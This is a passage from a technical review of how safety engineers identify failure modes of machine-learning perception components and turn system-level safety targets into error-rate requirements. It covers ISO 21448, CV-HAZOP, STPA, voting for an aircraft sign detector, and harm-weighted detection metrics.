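An accurate output can still be unsafe. Smith and colleagues explain this by separating three limits that engineers often treat as one: what counts as accurate, what the requirement allows, and what is safe for the system. Suppose that a lane position counts as accurate within 10 cm and meets the requirement within 20 cm. In a narrow lane, an error of 8 cm might be unsafe even though it is within both limits.

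The four modes cover every hazardous output, because any output is either accurate or not and either expected or not. But they achieve this by being very general. "Unexpected with error" includes every dangerous mistake that nobody thought of, without identifying any of them. Smith and colleagues accept this and offer the scheme as a guide to systematic thinking rather than an exhaustive list.

The two failure modes in which the output is accurate are the most useful addition, because testers who only compare outputs with labels will miss them. For example, a stop-sign detector might correctly report a sign that a lorry is carrying to a building site. If the requirement is simply to detect stop signs, more training would not help. Engineers would have to change the requirement or have another component decide whether a sign applies to the car.

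### How ISO 21448 connects weaknesses to accidents

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) gives the example of an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

The standard's causal model separates the three meanings of "failure mode". Its term for the weakness is "functional insufficiency", which may lie in the specification or in performance. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example of an object detector, the specification is insufficient if the developers chose a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, and performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles within that range.

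Neither weakness has any effect until a triggering condition activates it. The condition includes the object itself and anything else that contributes to the error, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The detector then gives a wrong output, and the car may behave hazardously, for example by failing to brake. This causes harm only in some situations. A failure to brake may do no damage if there is no obstacle ahead or if the driver in front moves out of the way.

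Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect how hazardous behaviour turns into harm. The presence of a stopped car affects both. Its colour affects only the camera image, so it may trigger a missed detection but does not make the crash worse. Road friction makes no difference to the camera in their example, but it affects whether the approaching car can stop. Testers looking for triggering conditions can therefore leave friction out, while those estimating severity must include it.

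Under the standard, engineers identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and change the design if the risk is too high. Next, they test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A separate clause covers the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, which the earlier analysis may have missed.

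The standard suggests that engineers analyse the system's architecture for insufficiencies, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima criticise it for not giving a concrete method. ISO has had it marked for revision since October 2025. Safety engineers still argue for its wider use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) calls for developers to combine it with the older standard and the newer standards for AI.

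### Listing triggering conditions with guide words

One concrete method comes from Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They applied guide words to the whole process of seeing, from the light source to the algorithm, where Molloy and McDermid applied them to its result. They worked in five steps:

1. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which passes digital data to an algorithm. Anything that causes a loss of information along the way counts as a hazard.
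2. They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, individual objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. They described each location with parameters, 52 in all. Those for the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.
4. They chose 17 guide words. Seven were standard, and the others covered space and time, such as "close" and "faster".
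5. At least three of them went through every combination at each location. They wrote down what it could mean, what would follow, and how that could harm the result.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings. After a year of work, the team had 947 entries. The table below applies the method to a stop-sign detector and adds the wrong output and a possible weakness for each circumstance.

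| Parameter and guide word | Triggering condition | Wrong output | Weakness to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source intensity: more | Low sun overexposes the sign | Missed sign | Few overexposed signs in the training data |
| Object reflectance: as well as | Headlights cause a patch of glare on the sign | Missed sign | Training images taken mostly by day |
| Reflectance of nearby objects: close | A shop window mirrors a sign from another road | False sign | No examples that teach the network to ignore reflections |
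| Particles in the medium: more | Falling snow hides part of the sign | Missed or late sign | No snow in the training data |
| Camera exposure: less | The sign is too dark at dusk until the car is close | Late sign | Detection range specified for daylight only |

The five rows contain only three kinds of wrong output, and a hundred more rows would add few new ones, but every row adds a new triggering condition.

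Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries were relevant, 552 were not, and 106 could not be decided from existing images. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three popular test datasets. KITTI, which consists of street scenes, contained 76, or about a quarter. Two sets of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. An algorithm could therefore do well on all three datasets without being tested on most of the relevant hazards.

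The team also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. They marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. Errors were 1.05 to 2.23 times as frequent in the marked areas as in the images overall. This is good evidence that many entries describe real difficulties, but it doesn't show whether the list is missing any. Zendel and colleagues did not consider the list final, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* later reported more than 1,000 entries.

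Learned components can also fail in ways that do not fit easily into a model based on lost information. A network may miss a stop sign with unfamiliar lettering, even when the camera captures every detail, because the training data contained nothing like it. The guide words may help an analyst identify unusual lettering as a possible problem, but not predict which of the many possible unusual features will matter to a particular network.

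### Starting from the control of the car

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too early or too late. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each of these dangerous cases.

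For the car at a stop sign, one dangerous case is that the planning software does not command the brakes. The detector may have missed the sign, or it may have reported the sign correctly and the planner may have ignored it because the map showed no sign there. In the second case, neither component has failed by its own specification, so separate lists of component failures could easily omit it.

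Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for whole vehicles, though in their experience it needs extensions where a driver and a car share control. For perception, they prefer to follow the flow of information, as HAZOP does. This division is sensible because STPA can show that a late detection is dangerous and find faulty interactions between components, but it has no special way to discover that a network is slow to detect signs at dusk.

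### Listing weaknesses in data and models

Developers can also look for weaknesses at the point in development where they enter. Manufacturers use a process FMEA to list what can go wrong at each step of making a product. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving lorry developer Torc, applies the same idea to machine learning. It divides development into eleven steps, beginning with requesting data and collecting it. At the collection step, a team might ask what would happen if all its photographs came from one season.

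A team can check every step, but "unrepresentative data" can mean a lack of snow, of children, of foreign signs or of something nobody has considered. The same difficulty appears in the requirements for a pedestrian detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). They are exact about outputs, allowing the detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. But the five requirements for complete data specify only a "sufficient range" of something, such as environmental conditions, pedestrians or degrees of occlusion.

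### How complete are the lists?

A machine-learning component can fail much more often under a condition that its dataset omits. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network that recognises stop signs on a standard set of German traffic-sign images. It missed 3.33% of them. They noticed that the dataset did not include snow, so they added artificial snow to the images. The network then missed 32.6%.

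In their other experiment, Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway tracks and other objects in images. They checked how many pairs of labels from a list appeared together in at least one test image, and found that 712 of 714 did. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When they added artificial fog, the average overlap between the areas that the network marked and the correct ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage check could not detect that fog was missing because it only counted pairs of labels already on the list.

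Checking pairs also leaves out larger combinations. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give 760 pairs of settings, which a test team might manage to cover, but more than a million combinations of all 20. A network that works in snow at noon and on a clean sign at dusk may still fail on a snowy sign at dusk with headlights behind it. Sahu and Carlan add that a single image is enough to count a pair as covered, even if it represents that situation poorly.

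Software can search for weak regions without a list of named conditions. In one method that Sahu and Carlan tried, software recorded which combinations of the network's internal neurons became active during testing, then altered images to produce combinations that had never occurred with the test data. The network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in the altered images.

That result shows that the network has large weak regions, but it is hard to interpret for safety purposes because the altered images may not resemble anything a car's camera would record. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether artificial defects can occur within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. They also point to a 2024 method, CIT4DNN, that searches the images a generative model can produce for rare combinations of features. This should give more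 realistic images, but it limits the search to what the generator has learned. If the generator's training data contained no fog, a long search without failures is little evidence of how the component performs in fog.

Simulation is another way to test completeness. Within one driving scenario, such as a left turn across traffic, *The Missing Link* requires engineers to list every sequence of misperceptions that could cause a crash. To support this analysis, it suggests fault trees, FMEA or CFMEA (a version of FMEA for perception that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published in 2019). Engineers can then simulate random drives and check that each crash caused by misperception contains a sequence on the list. If even one of these crashes does not, the list is incomplete. If they all do, confidence in the list depends on how realistic the simulated errors are and how many drives the engineers ran.

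### An allowance for what nobody listed

Since the lists will be incomplete, a safety argument can set aside part of the risk budget for what is missing. *The Missing Link* does this explicitly. If γ is the highest acceptable probability of a crash caused by misperception, engineers divide it so that

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

Each numbered term sets a limit on crashes from one listed combination of scenario and misperceptions, and the residual term, γ_res, sets a limit on all other crashes. If the listed combinations do not overlap, every crash counts toward exactly one term, so the sum is valid even though the list is incomplete.

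Evidence for γ_res is hard to find. *The Missing Link* suggests using a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual. This assumes that data about crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars, and it leaves out unreported crashes.

The first assumption becomes weaker as the car improves, because crashes outside the listed scenarios make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an automated car starts with the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and its developers make the listed scenarios ten times safer without affecting the others. Out of every 100 original crashes, 9.94 remain in the listed scenarios and 0.6 outside them, so the unlisted share rises from 0.6% to almost 6%. If the listed scenarios become a hundred times safer,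 that share rises to about 38%.

NHTSA's list also describes what vehicles were doing before a crash, such as turning left, rather than the conditions that impair a camera's perception, so it might include every scenario and still omit every triggering condition. *The Missing Link* handles triggering conditions separately within each scenario. Engineers measure the rate of dangerous misperceptions under each listed condition, such as rain, and put all other drives into a "nominal" group with its own rate.

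Unlisted conditions count toward the measured nominal error rate, but only as often as they appear in the test data. Suppose fog is not on the list, it affects 1% of nominal drives, and the detector makes a dangerous error in half of those drives and in 1% of the rest. The true nominal rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%. Test data without fog would give 1%, however much of it was collected.

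Engineers can use misses recorded in actual use to estimate how likely the next miss is to have a new triggering condition. They sort the misses by triggering condition, then divide the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of misses. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. With 1,000 misses and 40 conditions that occurred once each, the next miss should have about a 4% chance of coming from a new condition.

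This estimate requires the network and its operational profile to stay the same, so retraining the network or expanding to a new city undermines it. It also counts all misses equally, although the unlisted ones may be more dangerous. A manufacturer could count only misses that led to hazardous behaviour, but a roadworthy car should have too few of these for a useful estimate.

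## How does a system target become an error rate for a neural network?

A list of failure modes supplies the events in a fault tree, but the calculation also requires a probability for each event. Engineers can estimate this probability for valves and pumps by counting failures among many similar parts. This method doesn't work for a trained network because its errors are systematic, so engineers have to decide what the network's failure probability means before they can compare it with a system target.

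### The failure probability of a fixed network

For Pai, the probability comes from the inputs. A fixed network is either always right or always wrong about a given image, but nobody knows which image the camera will take next. The operational profile gives each possible input x a probability Pr(x). Let w(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The failure probability is then

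Pr(failure) = Σ w(x) Pr(x),

which is the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network reads every sign at an airport correctly except one, which it always misses. If 2% of all encounters between aircraft and signs involve that sign, the failure probability is 2%, even though the network is deterministic. An aircraft that always passes the sign on the way to its gate will experience the failure on every trip, while an aircraft at another airport may never experience it. The 2% is an average over the fleet, as are system targets in aviation.

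In machine-learning theory, the generalisation error of a model is its expected loss on inputs drawn from the operational profile, where the loss measures how bad each output is. It is calculated by multiplying the loss on each input by the probability of that input and adding the results. The simplest loss is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the same as w(x), so the two sums are identical and the generalisation error equals the failure probability. The equality does not hold for other kinds of loss. An average squared error in metres, for instance, is not a probability and cannot be used in a fault tree.

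The equality is useful because developers already estimate generalisation error whenever they test a model on data it was not trained on. The share of wrong answers on a representative test set estimates the number required for the fault tree.

Two conditions apply. Each input must have one correct answer, and the operational profile must stay the same. Pai treats the failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls it an essential prerequisite that the inputs in use fit the distribution identified during development.

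### Why software usually has no number

Conventional practice assigns software an assurance level but no failure probability. Pai follows this for the ordinary programs in the example below and leaves their errors out of the fault tree. However, the tree includes the network's failure to detect a sign, with a probability, alongside random hardware failures. Pai acknowledges that this departs from ARP4761, the aviation guidelines for safety assessment, which assign such probabilities only to hardware.

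The reason for applying the formula to networks but not to ordinary code is practical. It would apply equally well to a faulty line of code, which also fails on particular inputs. But developers normally remove the bugs they find, and those that remain are too rare to measure, while a network's remaining errors are frequent enough to count. A few hundred independent test images can distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%.

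Delseny and colleagues also want the specification of learned components to include error rates, but for a different reason. They argue that learned components have random errors as well as systematic ones, while standards such as ISO 26262 consider only systematic errors in software. Pai's definition does not depend on this claim. Even if all of a fixed network's errors are systematic, it still has a failure probability because its inputs vary.

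In the white paper, Delseny and colleagues are more doubtful about measured rates, warning that probabilities measured on a dataset cannot serve "as is" as safety indicators because the dataset is not the real environment. Theorems from learning theory limit the gap between error rates on the dataset and in the real environment, but the classical ones are too weak for deep networks. They estimate that keeping the gap below 10⁻⁵ for a network of typical complexity would take about 10¹⁵ training samples.

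A further difficulty is that tests measure errors per image, while safety targets limit failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues consider a recogniser that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. It fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, where a car might meet an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. The same network could therefore meet its safety target on one road and miss it by a wide margin on another.

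They also distinguish three situations, according to how a model's error compares with the acceptable risk. If the error is much smaller, the existing standards for software are enough. If the two are similar, engineers must control both the model's errors and ordinary development mistakes. If the error is much larger, careful development alone cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the system needs protection that is independent of the model. Most camera-based detectors are in the third situation, including the one in Pai's example.

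### From flight hours to images: an aircraft braking system

The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), and Pai later revised its fault tree and calculations. A neural network checks each image from a camera on the front of a taxiing aircraft for no-entry signs, which mark areas that the aircraft must not enter. When the network detects a sign in enough images, the system warns the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning.

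The pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree divides this limit among the hardware, the brake controller, the crew-warning system and the sign detector, meaning the network and the processing before and after it. The detector's share for missed signs is a tenth of the limit, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for an average flight of four hours. The aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

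The next step is to find how many images the network can use. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres in that time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system examines 12 images in its detection window, which would mean about ten images per second.

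The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the 12 results are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

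C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven, so for p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more misses bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the network could be somewhat worse. The formula reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124, which Pai sets as the limit for the generalisation error. Pai sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the miss rate in tests. The difference allows for a network that does slightly worse in use than in tests, and it affects how much test data the developers need.

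By this calculation, the network can miss a sign in one image out of ten and the system can still meet its target of one missed sign in 5,000. The network's allowed error rate is higher because the 12 images provide redundancy, as the two sensors do in the braking function. Engineers call this arrangement a voting gate because the result depends on how many inputs agree.

The tolerable miss rate depends strongly on how many detections the system requires for confirmation. It is 0.124 when the system requires six, about 0.17 for five, and about 0.08 for seven. But a lower threshold makes false warnings more likely. If the network reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, and these errors are independent, the probability of a false confirmation in a window of 12 such images is 5 × 10⁻⁴ with a threshold of six and 4 × 10⁻³ with a threshold of five. Pai does not yet include false detections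 in the model and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

The original study, by Dmitriev and colleagues, gave a tolerable miss rate of 0.19. According to Pai, they used a confirmation threshold of five and a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, with little justification for either. Most of the difference from 0.124 comes from the threshold. With five detections required, the binomial formula allows a miss rate of about 0.17, and a miss rate of 0.19 gives a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign, twice the target. Both calculations also assume that the network's errors are independent from one image to the next, and this assumption has a much larger effect than the differences between them.

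### When misses come together

The 12 images show the same sign within just over a second, under the same light and through the same camera. Faded paint or sun behind the sign would affect all of them. Pai accepts that the results are not independent. The network keeps no memory from one image to the next, but its outputs are related because its inputs are.

The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the network misses the sign in 10% of images on average, so it exactly meets Pai's requirement.

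| How the misses occur | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| Signs differ slightly in difficulty (miss rates of 10% ± 3 points) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | just within it |
| Signs differ more (10% ± 9.5 points) | 8 × 10⁻³ | about 40 times |
| 1% of signs are missed in 90% of images | 0.01 | 50 times |
| The network misses all 12 images or none | 0.1 | 500 times |
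| The network misses exactly seven images or none | 0.17 | about 860 times |

In the second and third rows, each sign has its own miss rate, and the ± figure is the standard deviation of those rates. The rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions that vary. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for only slight differences between signs. If most signs have miss rates between 7% and 13%, the detector just meets its target. If the spread is three times as wide, it falls short of the target by a factor of 40.

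The fourth row is probably closest to how a real detector behaves. The network almost always fails to confirm the difficult 1% of signs, which alone makes the probability of missing a sign about 0.01. To keep the average at 10%, it must miss the other 99% of signs in about 9.2% of images, which adds only 3 × 10⁻⁵ to that probability. Improving the network on ordinary signs would therefore lower the average miss rate but leave the probability of missing a sign near 0.01.

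At the same average miss rate, the system fails more often if the misses come in groups of exactly seven than if the network misses all 12 images together, because seven misses are enough to make the system fail. A network could approach this pattern if it sometimes failed to recognise a sign until the aircraft was close, and so detected it only in the last five images, one short of the threshold.

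For this rule and an average miss rate of 10%, differences between the images of one approach reduce the risk as long as the misses remain independent. A sign looks larger as the aircraft approaches, so the miss rate will usually fall from the first image to the last. If it is 20% for the first four images and 5% for the other eight, the average is still 10%, but the probability of missing the sign is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the binomial formula gives. Differences between approaches are dangerous when some signs are hard to detect in nearly every image.

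The calculation also excludes some causes of clustering, because Pai assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene faithfully, and that the data arrive intact. These assumptions are reasonable for an example, but a dirty lens would affect every image of every sign until someone cleaned it. In a real aircraft, engineers would have to include lens contamination separately in the fault tree.

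Delseny and colleagues require the protection around an inaccurate model to be independent of that model. The voting rule is separate software, but its only input is the network's output, so it filters out brief errors and passes on persistent ones. Another sensor or a separately trained network might catch some of the persistent errors, to the extent that it fails on different signs.

### What the independent model can still do

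Pai replies to the objection about independence that engineers must use the binomial model only to set the requirements. To show that a detector meets them, engineers need realistic sequences of images, with all the correlations that occur in use. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. Any detector that meets the requirements should therefore meet the system target.

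The reply works if engineers test every requirement in the set. The first requires the detector to miss a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If they test this on real approaches, the result already includes any clustering, so a detector that passes is good enough however its misses are distributed. The limit of 0.1 per image then serves as a design target, giving developers a rough idea of how good a network they need before they spend money on testing whole approaches.

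Realistic data don't help if engineers use them only to check the limit per image, because that limit applies to the average miss rate, which is the same for every detector in the table. The detector that misses all 12 images together would pass, but it would fail to warn the crew about one sign in ten. A requirement derived from the target per sign should ensure that the target is met, and the limit per image does not.

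Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses among the 12 images in a sequence to 0.187, which is the average share plus one standard deviation under the binomial model. If this limit applies to every sequence, no sequence may contain more than two misses, so clustering can never produce the seven misses that cause a failure. But the limit is then far stricter than the system target. Even a network with independent misses and a rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of sequences. If the limit applies only to the average over many sequences, it adds nothing because the required rate of 0.1 is already stricter.

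It is more useful to give clustered misses their own share of the budget, as engineers do for common-cause failures in hardware. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 on ordinary signs uses up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the target, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for signs that it misses in nearly every image. At most about one sign encounter in 6,700 may then involve such a sign. This requirement is much harder to meet than a miss rate of 10%, but it addresses the right problem, because developers would have to search for faded, tilted or badly lit signs and test the network on each kind.

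The SMIRK and York lane-keeping studies also set requirements that allow for clustering, but neither based its allowance on measured correlations. Without such measurements, an engineer cannot tell which row of the table applies.

A test can show much less once correlated data are counted correctly. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested networks that detect cars in laser scans from KITTI and nuScenes, two datasets of recorded drives. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those it accepts. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the detector still met the target in another, such as rain.

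When Patel and Jung counted every scan as an independent observation, the data showed that some thresholds no longer met the target at long distances or in rain. But scans from one drive resemble each other, so they also counted each recording as a single observation. On that basis, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met or failed any of the limits they considered.

Patel and Jung also found that a detector can meet an error target without being useful. A scan in which the detector accepts nothing counts as having no wrong detections, so a very strict threshold can achieve a low error rate by rejecting almost everything. Thresholds that still met the limit in a new condition rejected most of the correct detections there, and each of those was a car that would have been missing from the data sent to the vehicle's planning software. Patel and Jung therefore report both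 the error rate and the share of correct detections that the detector keeps.

### Outputs that are numbers

A sign detector's answer is either right or wrong, but many networks estimate a quantity, such as a distance or a position, and are almost never exactly right. Average error is a common measure of their accuracy, but it can be small even when a few errors are dangerous.

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, proposes using the exceedance rate instead. Engineers choose a threshold τ beyond which an error counts as a failure. The exceedance rate is the share of test samples in which the size of the error is greater than τ:

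exceedance rate = (number of samples with |error| > τ) / (number of samples).

This turns a continuous output into a series of right and wrong answers, so Pai's definition of failure probability applies again. It also makes the threshold part of the safety argument, because if τ is too lenient, the network can cause a hazard without any of its outputs counting as a failure.

The thesis applies the method to a system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. A network uses the last 12 seconds of flight data to predict how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. The navigation standard for the approach allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles. Errors in the two directions can combine, so Dalla Corte divides this limit by √2 and rounds down to get the largest permissible threshold, 0.2 nautical miles or 0.0033 degrees of latitude.

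Misleading guidance would be a major failure condition. For such conditions, the thesis allows an exceedance rate of at most 5%, minus an allowance for worse performance in use than in tests. The 5% does not come from a fault tree. Dalla Corte describes the limits as ambitious for current technology but achievable, and relies on monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight to cover the remaining risk. For comparison, the limit for random hardware faults that cause the same failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

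Engineers divide the data by conditions such as light and visibility, and a second limit applies to the groups where the network performs worst. For a major failure condition, it allows an exceedance rate of up to 7.5% in those groups. In an illustrative set of results, the rate is 0.8% over all samples, 0.3% by day with visibility above 5 kilometres, and 4.8% at night with visibility below 1 kilometre. A limit for each group would catch a condition in which the network does much worse than its overall rate, but only if someone thought to make that condition a group.

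Dalla Corte also sketches how to convert an exceedance rate into a probability of failure per flight hour. The conversion depends on whether a single exceedance causes a failure or it takes several, either in a row or within a certain time. Suppose the network makes five predictions a second, or 18,000 an hour, and 5% of them exceed the threshold. If one exceedance were enough, failure within the hour would be practically certain. If it takes eight in a row and exceedances are independent, the probability is at most 18,000 × 0.05⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is well below the limit for hardware faults.

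Independent errors are even less plausible here than for the sign detector, because each prediction uses the last 60 samples of flight data and, at this rate, successive predictions share 59 of them. If the exceedances came in ten-second runs, the same 5% would produce 18 runs every hour, each long enough to cause a failure. The thesis therefore leaves the conversion to future work and recommends that developers analyse how a network's errors are correlated over time.

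## How can requirements count only the errors that cause harm?

A limit on a detector's average miss rate counts every miss equally, whether or not it is dangerous. The average can therefore improve while the car becomes more dangerous, for example if a retrained detector finds more of the distant parked cars but misses the car in front more often.

### Errors with unequal consequences

Standard scores penalise a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead rate each error by the effort that it would demand of the car. For a missed object, this is the hardest braking that the car would need at any moment during the miss. If the object keeps a constant speed, the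 braking needed at a given moment is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car 50 metres ahead in the same lane requires gentle braking of about 1.1 m/s². At 10 metres, the figure is 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking.

For a phantom object, Kaul and colleagues calculate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it, which depends on both how hard and how long it would brake. In one recording, a detector reported a nonexistent car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Counting errors can therefore rank systems wrongly. On nuScenes, one system produced more phantom cars than another (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less total unnecessary braking, because its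 phantoms were briefer or required gentler braking.

Across three detection systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. That range depends heavily on how they decide which objects the car could hit. Their filter ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that it rated critical were not in the car's path. A stricter filter kept only 2% of the missed objects, but it could overlook a car about to change course. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth studying but advise against using them for safety certification.

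Whether a miss causes harm depends on its length as well as its position. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that losing the car in front for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

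Scores that account for harm also predict crashes better. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors' scores with how often a simulated car using each detector crashed. Mean average precision, the most common score for detectors, had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The correlation rose to 0.925 for a score that also checks whether the predicted box covers the real object, as seen from the car, and doesn't place the object farther away than it really is.

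Liao and colleagues then retrained an end-to-end driving model so that errors on the near side of an object counted more. Its collision rate on recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the original model, which had the higher collision rate.

The choice of score can also change how useful an extra sensor appears. When Liao and colleagues added roadside laser scanners to a car's own, the ordinary score rose from 57.0 to 67.5. A score that penalises placing objects too far away rose only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to make this mistake.

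A high correlation helps developers choose between detectors, but it doesn't give them a limit on how often a detector may make a particular error. Liao and colleagues convert a 7.5-point gain in their score into 2.81 fewer collisions a year at one intersection, but they assume the correlation, the spread of the scores and a linear relationship between score and collisions. *EPSM* (2025), which combines the safety of object and lane detection in one score, warns that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Engineers have to start from the crash and work back to the error to obtain such a limit.

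### From a crash to a single missed frame

*The Missing Link* uses a safety case template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) to count only the errors that cause harm. The template connects a limit on crashes caused by misperception to error rates that a developer can measure on individual frames (single camera images or laser scans).

The central concept is the hazardous misperception pattern, which has two parts. The first is a driving scenario in which some behaviour by the car would lead to a crash. The second is the set of all sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches, the dangerous behaviour is turning too early. One sequence of errors that would cause it is failing to detect the approaching car for long enough that the planning software starts the turn.

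The probability of a crash from one pattern is then a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and errors).

The vertical bar means "given". Engineers already need the first factor, the exposure, for the hazard analysis of the whole car. They can estimate the last factor by inserting the errors into simulated drives and counting crashes, or cautiously set it to 1. Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector, so its developers can reduce the risk by lowering that factor.

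Measuring the middle factor directly is difficult because a reasonable detector rarely produces a whole dangerous sequence. The template therefore splits it by perception conditions, such as rain or an unusual paint colour, which affect what the detector sees but not how the car moves:

P(errors | scenario) = Σ P(errors | scenario, condition) × P(condition | scenario).

The frequency of each condition can come from outside the project, for example from weather services or vehicle sales figures. Engineers usually draw up the conditions with methods such as guide words, but *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses an algorithm to learn them from a detector's successes and failures. The algorithm groups similar conditions and calculates how often the detector fails in each group. Each group is represented by a typical example, such as a city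 street on a clear day with a certain image contrast. The algorithm can only use conditions that someone recorded, so it would miss a problem with wet leaves if the data did not include them.

The last step connects the probability of the sequence to the error rate in a single frame, using a formula that can differ between conditions. *The Missing Link* treats position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but treats those caused by a car's reflective surface as persistent, because the surface stays the same throughout the approach.

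The result is what *The Missing Link* calls a risk-aware performance metric. Testers collect frames from one scenario under one condition and measure the share in which the detector makes the error that matters there. For the left turn, that error might be missing a vehicle within 20 metres. A missed bicycle behind the car would lower an ordinary accuracy score but not affect this metric.

This structure also limits the work needed after developers retrain the detector. The scenarios, conditions and test frames stay the same, so developers only have to measure the single-frame error rates again and recalculate the bounds that depend on them. If engineers change the brakes or the software that tracks objects between frames, the length of a dangerous sequence may change, and they must repeat that part of the analysis.

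### A stopped car ahead

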